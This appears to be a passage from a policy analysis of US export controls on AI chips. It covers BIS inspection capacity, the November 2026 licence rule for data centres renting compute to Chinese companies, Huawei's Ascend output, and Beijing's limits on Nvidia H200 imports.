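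If the allegation about the Japanese front company is true, it exposes a weakness in the tier system. Japan was in Tier 1, so a Japanese-owned company could have bought the servers without a licence by signing a certificate. A cap on Singapore would not have stopped that purchase.

The case has also been slow. Prosecutors date the order for 1,000 servers to around April 2025, when Commerce had already been investigating Megaspeed for months, and the first charges involving the company came at least 20 months after that. BIS's country allocations would have lasted only three years, so an investigation this long could have finished after most of the allowance was gone.

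### Too few inspectors

BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025. Grunewald and Fist report that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS has carried out roughly 1,500 checks a year on foreign buyers, but these cover all the goods it controls, including aircraft parts and machine tools.

Allianz Trade's count implies about 6,600 data centres outside the United States. If BIS checked nothing else, it could visit each one about once every four years. Most don't contain enough AI chips to be worth a visit, but smugglers also use warehouses and offices that no list of data centres would include.

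An officer in Southeast Asia who made three visits a week for 48 weeks would make 144 visits a year. If the region had 300 sites with licensed chips, the officer could visit each about once every two years, assuming no other duties and no follow-up visits. Hiring ten more officers would cost a few million dollars a year, which is small compared with a single $510 million diversion. BIS could also use its officers better by sending them to sites where chips had stopped responding to location checks.

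### How much error a cap can tolerate

The accuracy BIS needs depends on what the cap is for. If the aim is to stop a country building a frontier cluster, BIS can tolerate a large error in its count. BIS set approved companies' limits about a year behind the frontier, so its 2027 limit of about 320,000 H100-equivalents implies a frontier cluster of that size in early 2026. To match it, a country with its full 50,000 would have had to hide another 270,000, more than five times its allocation. An error of 10%, or 5,000 chips, would hardly matter.

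Stopping leaks to China requires much better accuracy. If every country had filled its allocation, the total would have been 7.5 million chips, and a 2% leak to China would have amounted to 150,000 chips, slightly more than the CNAS estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Many countries would not have used their full allocation, but even with only 2.5 million chips installed, a 6% leak would have sent China the same number.

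Ordinary breakdowns could easily hide losses that small. If 5% of chips fail each year and nobody inspects the failed ones, officials can't tell a country with unreliable hardware from one that is selling chips to smugglers. Counting licences more carefully wouldn't help, because the missing chips all had valid licences when they arrived.

BIS could detect missing chips by inspecting a random sample. If 2% of the chips in a country are missing, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. BIS would need a complete list of the chips and the right to inspect any of them at short notice. Even if inspectors found every chip in the sample, they would learn only where the chips were, not who was using them, and a Chinese company can lawfully rent some of them without moving any.

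## Covering computing power that is rented across borders

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, neither the country allocations nor the limits on companies depended on who was using the chips. If Malaysia had filled its allocation with 50,000 H100s, each in the building named on its licence, a Chinese company could have rented 20,000 of them without changing BIS's total for Malaysia.

Renting chips gives a company most of what it would get from buying them. The customer signs a contract with a data centre operator, sends its data over the network or on disks, and runs its own software on the operator's chips. When training ends, it downloads the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

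The operator keeps some control over rented chips. It can cut a customer off, it has billing records that officials can demand, and the customer can't move the chips to a military base. This is a decent safeguard when the customer is running a model, since the service stops when the access does, but it works poorly for training, because a customer that has already downloaded the model's weights can still use them elsewhere after being cut off.

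### What BIS allowed before November 2026

BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. A data centre could therefore serve customers in countries where exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

BIS planned to restrict some rented training through the AI Diffusion Rule, which put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights). If a Chinese company had rented chips abroad to train such a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, sending the company the weights would have required a licence. Tier 1 buyers also had to promise not to rent out their chips for training on that scale without permission. But BIS would generally have let customers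 rent chips for smaller training runs or for running finished models. Twenty thousand H100s at 40% of their rated speed need about five months to complete 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese company could have trained a model on that many chips for four months and stayed under the limit.

BIS never enforced these provisions. On the day it dropped the rule in May 2025, it warned cloud companies that chips used to train models for Chinese customers might need a licence, but only if the companies knew the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

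Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule also created confusion about whether sellers needed a licence to supply the most powerful chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A licence had been required since 2023, but the rule merged that requirement into a worldwide one, which BIS then said it wouldn't enforce. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sellers still needed a licence.

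BIS added that, "until further notice", this guidance did not require bona fide data centre operators to stop using or servicing chips. The guidance therefore covered who could receive chips but not who could rent them. A Chinese company that couldn't get 5,000 chips for its own subsidiary in Johor could still rent 5,000 from a Malaysian company there.

### A licence for data centres with Chinese customers

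BIS changed this in November 2026 by requiring a licence for the chips, though not for the rental itself. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including Iran and North Korea, but Chinese companies are by far the most likely to rent on this scale.

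The data centre can be anywhere abroad. For example, a Norwegian operator with a large Chinese customer needs a licence for new chips, even though Norway itself faces no licence requirement.

US export law already treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. BIS relies on this to require a licence when a data centre starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips don't move. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs the licence. Without this requirement, an operator could import chips for a local bank and rent them to a Chinese company a month later. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if whoever now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

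The firm also points out that sellers can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content. A server built in Taiwan is still subject to the rule if it contains a covered American chip.

The requirement depends on what each party knows. In US export law, people "know" something if they are aware that it is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to look. BIS therefore expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Suppose a Chinese AI lab rents through a Singapore company whose registered owner is a local lawyer. The data centre operator would have a good defence if it had asked for ownership records and received convincing forgeries, but not if it had asked nothing while a two-person company rented 5,000 chips.

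BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It reasoned that these don't pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal for the 628 megawatts that CSIS expected ByteDance to lease in Malaysia, since recommending videos is TikTok's main business. But the chips that rank videos can often train a language model too, so someone has to check how they are used. If a tenth of that capacity held B200s used for other work, it would be about 94 times BIS's threshold.

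Data centres in the United States appear to be outside the new control. A chip that stays in Virginia is never exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and BIS describes its target as "overseas data centers". This makes some sense, because American officials can demand a domestic operator's records or take it to court. But a Chinese customer can download model weights from Virginia as easily as from Johor, and BIS removed the control on model weights when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export-control law to remote access, so BIS would no longer have to regulate it through chip shipments.

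### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

BIS set the threshold for "significant" at more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s (at about 15,800 TPP each), 333 B200s, or 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so two racks fall below the threshold and three exceed it.

This is a low number compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let one buyer import more than twice as much every year without a licence. It is also far below the size of a frontier cluster. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

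Computing power below BIS's threshold can still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model from which it developed R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A company with 760 H100s could provide that much in about five months. BIS's threshold therefore permits a model like V3, which was close to the best available when DeepSeek released it in December 2024, but not one near the frontier two years later.

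TPP is an awkward unit for rented computing because it measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a week gets only 168,000 and would exceed it, if BIS looks at the most a customer can use at once. A limit on chip-hours over a year would better reflect how much training a customer could do, but officials would have to audit usage logs to enforce it, whereas they can check capacity from a contract.

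The threshold also applies to each data centre, not to a customer's total across data centres. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and the threshold would not require any of them to get a licence. Seven thousand chips spread across ten buildings are poorly suited to training one large model but would work well for running copies of a chatbot.

### An operator with three linked sites

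BIS counts "linked" data centres together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting one Chinese customer's work among several of its own buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Take a Japanese operator with linked sites in Tokyo, Osaka and Johor. All its chips are B200s, each with a TPP of about 36,000, and it has four customers:

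| Customer | Ultimate parent | Tokyo | Osaka | Johor | All sites | TPP (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | China | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 | 8.6 |
| Carmaker | China | 50 | 40 | 30 | 120 | 4.3 |
| Online shop (recommendations only) | China | 150 | 100 | 50 | 300 | 10.8 |
| Bank | Japan | 900 | 700 | 400 | 2,000 | 72.0 |

The bank's chips don't count because its parent is Japanese, and the shop's don't count because of the exception for recommender systems. That leaves the AI lab and the carmaker, with 360 chips and about 13 million TPP. The operator is over the threshold and needs a licence.

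The result depends on the sites being linked, because the two Chinese customers have only 5.4 million TPP in Tokyo, 4.3 million in Osaka and 3.2 million in Johor. The operator could probably change how its network is set up in a few weeks.

The result also depends on whether the two customers' chips count together. BIS refers to supplying "companies" in one part of its introduction to the rule and "an entity" in another. If each customer has its own limit of 12 million, the lab and the carmaker are both below it. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to such companies' combined access and recommends that businesses comment on how BIS calculates the total. Until BIS clarifies this, a careful operator would assume that all its Chinese customers count together.

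Small changes in the facts could reverse the answer. If the shop started using its chips to train a chatbot, the total would rise to almost 24 million. If a Japanese company bought the AI lab and moved its headquarters to Tokyo, the total would fall to 4.3 million. If the bank sublet 100 of its chips to a Chinese insurer, that would add 3.6 million, because BIS covers indirect access too. And if the operator replaced every B200 with a GB300, the lab alone would reach 14.4 million without renting any more chips.

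Read literally, once a data centre is over the threshold for providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, the requirement covers any advanced chip shipped to it, including one meant for the Japanese bank. The operator might need a licence for every future shipment because Chinese customers rent 360 of the 2,660 chips. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, the carmaker pays about $4.2 million a year and all the customers together pay about $93 million. The operator would do better to drop the carmaker or move its Chinese customers to a separate site.

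Many operators will probably reach the same conclusion, and Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating customers this way. BIS might welcome that, since large Chinese customers would be concentrated in fewer buildings, which would be easier to watch. But some of those buildings would belong to operators with no other customers and little to lose by lying.

### Existing services and the 90 days

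Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". BIS gives the 90 days to these data centres, although Johnson describes the period as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Goods already on their way to a buyer have a separate 30-day period, subject to conditions.

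An operator has to obtain the licence by February, not just apply for it, so one that applies in January will miss the deadline if officials take two months to decide. As a penalty, BIS threatens to restrict future exports to the operator, which is serious for a growing cloud company but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants. An operator in Johor with 10,000 H100s and a five-year lease to a Chinese customer might decide to keep the customer and do without new chips.

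BIS says it will review these applications case by case, so officials start with no presumption of approval or denial. It is stricter about ownership, and under its January 2026 rule it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. The same company may now have a better chance of using those chips if someone else owns them. There is a reasonable case for this, because the operator can cut off access and BIS can hold the operator accountable. A licence could also require the operator to keep logs or limit what customers train, though someone would have to enforce each condition.

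### Licences for five more countries

The November 2026 rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever their customers are. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule restores the licence requirements that applied to several other groups of countries before the AI Diffusion Rule.

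Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the transactions are reported. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly. The exemption doesn't cover the separate licence for serving Chinese customers. An American cloud company can fill a hall in Johor with chips without a licence as long as its Chinese customers there stay below the threshold. The Japanese operator in the example needs a licence to add chips there even if it drops both Chinese customers.

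For a small buyer, this can be stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule. A Malaysian university that wanted 50 H100s could have used the small-order exception, which BIS has removed along with most of the rule. But a large Malaysian cloud company no longer has to share 50,000 chips with everyone else in the country. It can ask for 100,000, and officials can agree without exceeding any published limit.

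How much the requirement hurts these buyers will depend on how officials review their applications. A presumption of approval would mean paperwork and a few months' delay, while a presumption of denial would come close to a ban. BIS's summary of the rule specifies case-by-case review for data centres with Chinese customers but gives no standard for the five countries.

BIS also intends to hold governments responsible. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This gives Malaysia and Singapore a strong reason to cooperate, but they would have to police the use of rented computing power, which they can't easily see. A customs officer can open a crate of servers, but finding out that a Singapore company's cloud account really belongs to a lab in Hangzhou requires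 access to contracts, payment records and perhaps the customer's data.

A related change covers companies that try to have chips made instead of buying or renting them. Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. Without this change, a Chinese company might have set up a design firm in Singapore and ordered AI chips from a factory in Taiwan while pretending they were for something harmless.

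### Whether any quantity cap survives

No country has an installed-base cap any more. The 12 million TPP threshold only determines when an operator must ask BIS for permission. BIS could license a data centre to provide a Chinese company with 100 times that amount, and it has published no total for a customer, an operator or a country.

The only general volume limit still in force is the January 2026 rule's 50% limit on sales to China, and rented chips don't count toward it. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 H200s in Malaysia, those chips use up none of the allowance because they haven't been exported to China.

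BIS could close that gap by limiting each Chinese company's total computing power, owned and rented. But rented capacity changes from hour to hour, and a company might use dozens of suppliers that don't know about one another, so every operator would have to report its Chinese customers' usage to a central register under the name of each customer's ultimate parent. The licences BIS now requires could provide some of this information for the largest contracts, but not for the many rentals below the threshold.

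### Reactions and the dispute over past deployments

The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But Wiley calls it "long-awaited", and it is 132 pages long, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its contents.

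BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. This could cause trouble, because BIS staff will have to interpret terms such as "linked" and "significant" that other people chose. Commerce issued the rule without first asking for comments, relying on its powers under a 2018 export control law. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing data centres must have their licences.

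Republicans who had wanted tighter controls welcomed the rule. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calling it "an important step" against loopholes that China had used for years. He added that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. B200s are not for sale to China, but BIS may still let Chinese companies rent them. Supporters of a complete ban could still object to the case-by-case reviews, the 760 H100s that each data centre may provide without a licence and the apparent omission of data centres in the United States.

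Cloud companies may be most worried by the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Operators had good reason to think they were acting legally, since BIS had twice told the industry that selling computing capacity was not an export.

The government's best argument probably rests on the word "for". BIS has long required a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese parents, and it calls the new control "a logical extension" of that requirement. If a Malaysian data-centre operator bought 10,000 chips because ByteDance had agreed to rent all of them, officials could say the operator had bought them for ByteDance. The argument is much weaker if the operator bought the chips for general use and a Chinese customer later rented some. And if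 the old requirement already covered rentals, it's hard to see why BIS needed to write a new one, or why it gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence.

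## Watching for other suppliers and substitutes

Limits on American chips work only if buyers can't make up for the chips they are denied. A Malaysian company that has used up its allowance might order processors from Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's. It might also buy used chips too old for the controls to cover, or get more work out of the chips it already owns. If these options make up the whole shortfall, the cap may still cost the company money, but it no longer limits its computing power.

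### Comparing what is withheld with what is for sale

A simple test compares two quantities:

withheld = what buyers would have installed − the cap

replaced = substitute chips for sale × H100-equivalents per chip × share of that power achieved in practice

The cap has stopped binding if the second is at least as large as the first, at a price buyers will pay.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100. Epoch expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. The table applies the test to Malaysia, using the 1.9 million H100-equivalents its planned data centres might have held, and to an imaginary small country. In it, both countries have the AI Diffusion Rule's allocation.

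| | Small country | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents wanted | 60,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Cap | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Withheld | 10,000 | 1,850,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs needed to replace them | 20,000 | 3,700,000 |
| Share of Huawei's 2026 output, by computing power | 1% | 210% |

A single large order from Huawei could offset the small country's cap, but Huawei's entire output for two years, at the 2026 rate, would not fill Malaysia's gap. These figures also assume that the chips perform as rated. If poor software let each Ascend do only 70% of the work its rating implies, the small country would need about 29,000 of them.

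How much more a buyer would pay for Ascends depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300. At those prices, replacing 10,000 H100-equivalents of 8-bit arithmetic would cost $400 million in Ascends and about $180 million in B300s. But the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, which is often what matters for running a chatbot. A company that mainly serves finished models might therefore pay little extra for Ascends, while one that trains models would pay more than twice as much.

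Old chips can substitute for small numbers of controlled chips. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and too low a performance density for BIS to control, so it would not have counted towards a country's allocation. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 79,000 V100s and more than three times as much electricity. Nvidia stopped making V100s years ago, so a buyer would have to find that many second-hand.

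### What Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

Its main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory, which CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only begun to make in quantity. Epoch AI therefore built its estimate by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

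| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, more widely available memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign high-bandwidth memory, mainly from a stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in late 2024, before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei seems to have designed the 950PR around the shortage. The chip reads memory at about half the speed of an H100, which matters less when a model is processing a user's question than when it is generating the answer.

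Making the processors limits volume less. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Ascends would need at most 20,000. But SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished product, compared with three months for similar chips at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

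Forecasts of Huawei's AI chip output for 2026 have varied widely. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put it at about 300,000 chips unless smuggled or Chinese-made memory filled the gap in memory supply. The same month, RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models. A die is one piece of silicon, and each 910C contains two, so 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 910Cs.

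Much of the disagreement is therefore about units and memory. SemiAnalysis described what would happen if high-bandwidth memory ran short, but half the chips in Epoch AI's estimate don't use it. The estimate for that half is also the least certain. Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 from a press report about Huawei's plans, and *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 950 line was still in limited production in September 2026. If Huawei made only half the 950PRs it planned, its output would fall to roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

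Other Chinese designers add less to the supply of chips than their targets suggest. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, the most important after Huawei, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but it needs the same scarce memory and factory capacity as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic output by computing power, which would put the national total at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

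Analysts agree more about the next few years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei's production capacity would fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. Epoch AI expects about 1% in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, on optimistic assumptions about memory factories.

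That would still be far less than Nvidia makes, but more than the 7.5 million allocated to all 150 or so Tier 2 countries combined. A fixed cap can therefore become easy to get around while the rival supplier is still far behind Nvidia. Officials should compare Huawei's exports with the cap rather than with Nvidia's sales.

### Few chips left to export

Chinese demand has so far been high enough to absorb all the AI chips Huawei makes. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought US permission to ship more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to House committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, but even a third of that number would exceed Huawei's output for the whole year. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that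 Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

Huawei is nevertheless trying to sell abroad. Its most concrete offer is a bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips, described in The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. It would be the first confirmed Ascend export. The chips would provide about 1,000 H100-equivalents at most, less than one buyer could have imported each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. The bid still led the US State Department to approach Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer.

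Malaysia's government is considering a larger purchase. Stan, relaying Bloomberg, reports that it is leaning towards 910Cs for a national AI project worth about $494 million, but has signed nothing. If it spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get nearly 25,000, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents on paper. That is about 1% of what Malaysia's planned data centres could have held, but 40% of the country's old allocation.

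Huawei may also fall under American jurisdiction. The US government warned in 2025 that using Huawei's 910C chip anywhere could violate its export rules. The Next Web reports that Malaysia announced a Huawei-based AI system that year, then distanced itself from it after the White House raised concerns. A government that needs American licences for its other data centres has a strong reason to heed such a warning, but it has less to lose by ignoring the warning if the US stops granting them.

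Malaysia may be getting closer to that point. A week after the November 2026 rule took effect, The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia had suspended supplies to the region. Four days later, Huawei Cloud began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei had announced that timetable in September, so it was not responding to Nvidia's decision, but the service gives customers cut off by Nvidia an alternative. If the rented chips stay in China, customs records will not show how many of them foreign customers are using.

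### Chips that China would not take

The US sales limit for China applies to chips that the Chinese government may not want its companies to buy. In January 2026, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200* quotes a source who said the conditions were so restrictive that customers weren't placing orders. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports that Nvidia had still delivered nothing by May, and that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Beijing was protecting its own chip industry.

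Beijing slightly eased its limits on buying Nvidia chips in July, when its AI companies were short of computing power. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies had to state how many chips they needed and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) adds that companies could use the H200s only for training and had to run finished models on Chinese chips. That left Huawei the work in which its chips are most competitive. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the change as a temporary measure to ease a training bottleneck and thought self-sufficiency was still the goal.

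China's planning agency approves each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Apart from the first 10,000 or so chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, officials wanted most of the allowance sent to Hong Kong. The two companies have no data centres there, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*.

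| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested from the US government, December 2025 to May 2026 | over 3,400,000 |
| Approved by the US government in the same period | 879,000 |
| Total Beijing was considering in July | under 200,000 |
| Known deliveries to the mainland by late August | about 20,000 |

The H200s that Washington approved had about as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for 2026, but Beijing let in only a small fraction of them. China can receive no more chips than its companies order, Washington permits or Beijing permits, whichever is smallest. In 2026 Beijing's limit was the smallest by a wide margin, so the American limit does not explain why so few H200s reached the mainland.

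This also weakens the limit as a bargaining tool, because Washington can't get much in return for chips that Beijing doesn't want. The buyer's government also chooses when to use the allowance. Under the January rule, any allowance China leaves unused this year remains available next year, so Beijing can keep American chips out while Huawei is expanding and admit a few hundred thousand when Chinese AI companies fall behind. A government could prevent this by making unused allowances expire. Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping has the same effect for now, but Nvidia could reverse it.

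### Whether American limits speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huawei's chairman has said that US controls pushed the company and the Chinese state to invest far more in domestic technology (Washington Examiner, *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch*, 2026). Fortune (2025) also reports that China put more money into its technology industry after the controls began. The controls also gave Huawei customers. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon looked set to dominate China's market for AI servers. In the autumn, Huawei said its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

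The usual reply is that Beijing would have paid for all this anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018. When Washington lifted its ban on the H200, many Chinese companies tried to switch back from Ascends, but their own government stopped them. This supports the reply, because it shows that the US ban wasn't the only reason Chinese companies were buying Ascends. It doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the United States had never restricted anything, because by 2026 Beijing had known for years that Washington might cut off supplies.

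Limits on finished chips send customers to Huawei, but Huawei already has more customers than it can serve. It lacks memory and advanced manufacturing equipment, and separate US controls restrict both. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive". Extra money will eventually build more memory factories, so limits on chip sales may speed up Chinese production later in the decade. For now, they seem to help Chinese production much less than the controls on memory and equipment hold it back.

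Extra customers could help Huawei improve its software sooner. Huawei's CANN is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site. Each lab that has to use Ascends finds faults for Huawei to fix, which makes the chips more useful to the next lab. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun, since Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

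Country caps would have added little to any of this in the short term. Brookings predicted in January 2025 that they would push Tier 2 countries towards suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones. That forecast was never properly tested, but Huawei had very few chips to sell those countries. The Next Web says the Trump administration dropped the caps partly to avoid losing markets to Huawei, and Huawei is bidding in Egypt even without the caps.

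### Nvidia's revenue

Brookings also expected the rule to reduce demand for American chips and therefore the money available to develop new ones. BIS never enforced the caps, so the nearest evidence comes from Nvidia's loss of most of its Chinese business. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives its net income as $65.3 billion. The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none from data-centre processors in China, according to a summary of its regulatory filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

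Nvidia has grown quickly but still appears to have lost sales in China. In early 2025, China provided about $5.5 billion of Nvidia's $44 billion quarterly revenue, or an eighth. At that share, Nvidia's revenue from China in the latest quarter would have been about $16 billion instead of the $2.4 billion it got from H200s. The difference suggests nearly $14 billion in lost sales, which would have raised total revenue by about 12%.

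But Nvidia would have lost the full $14 billion only if it could have made the extra chips. Epoch AI reports that memory is so scarce that Nvidia is considering using less of it in its next flagship chip. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Many of the chips it didn't sell to China would have come out of other customers' orders, so the true loss was probably well below that $14 billion. Beijing's import limits also caused part of the loss. The clearest cost is in chips already built. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers, worth about $12.5 billion at $25,000 each.

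So the claim that limits deprive American chipmakers of research money is weak while chips remain scarce, since a company that made $65 billion in profit in three months can afford to design its next chip.

### More work from the same chips

Efficiency gains let a country do more with the chips it already has, without needing a supplier. If the computation required for a given result falls by a factor of e each year, a fixed stock of C chips can do after t years what would have taken C × eᵗ chips at the start. If e is 2, a country with 50,000 H100s could after three years do what would originally have taken 400,000.

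A cap on chips limits training less as the computation needed for a given ability falls. Training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today takes 50,000 H100s about two months. If the same ability needs an eighth as much computation three years later, 1,700 H100s could produce it in about seven months. A single buyer could have imported that many under the small-order exception.

Better software can also multiply the output of a chip running a finished model. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test of two programs on the same GB300 rack, with each user receiving about 35 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. One program produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and the other 9,228. A country's allocation would have covered about 13,000 GB300s, which could have served roughly 700,000 simultaneous users with the first program and 3.4 million with the second. That nearly fivefold difference is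 larger than most of the differences in dispute over the size of the cap. But the test compared only two programs at one speed on one kind of machine, so it doesn't show that similar gains will come every year.

More efficient software doesn't necessarily help capped buyers catch up. Companies with a million chips can use the same software and get the same improvement per chip, so the ratio of their effective computing power to a capped country's stays the same.

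Cheaper AI may also make a cap more restrictive, because people use more AI when it costs less. The rush to buy H20 chips after DeepSeek released R1 suggests this. If efficiency doubles and use triples, a country needs 50% more chips than before.

### What the gap between models can show

The quality of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is easy to misread as evidence that chips hardly matter or that Chinese chips have already replaced American ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

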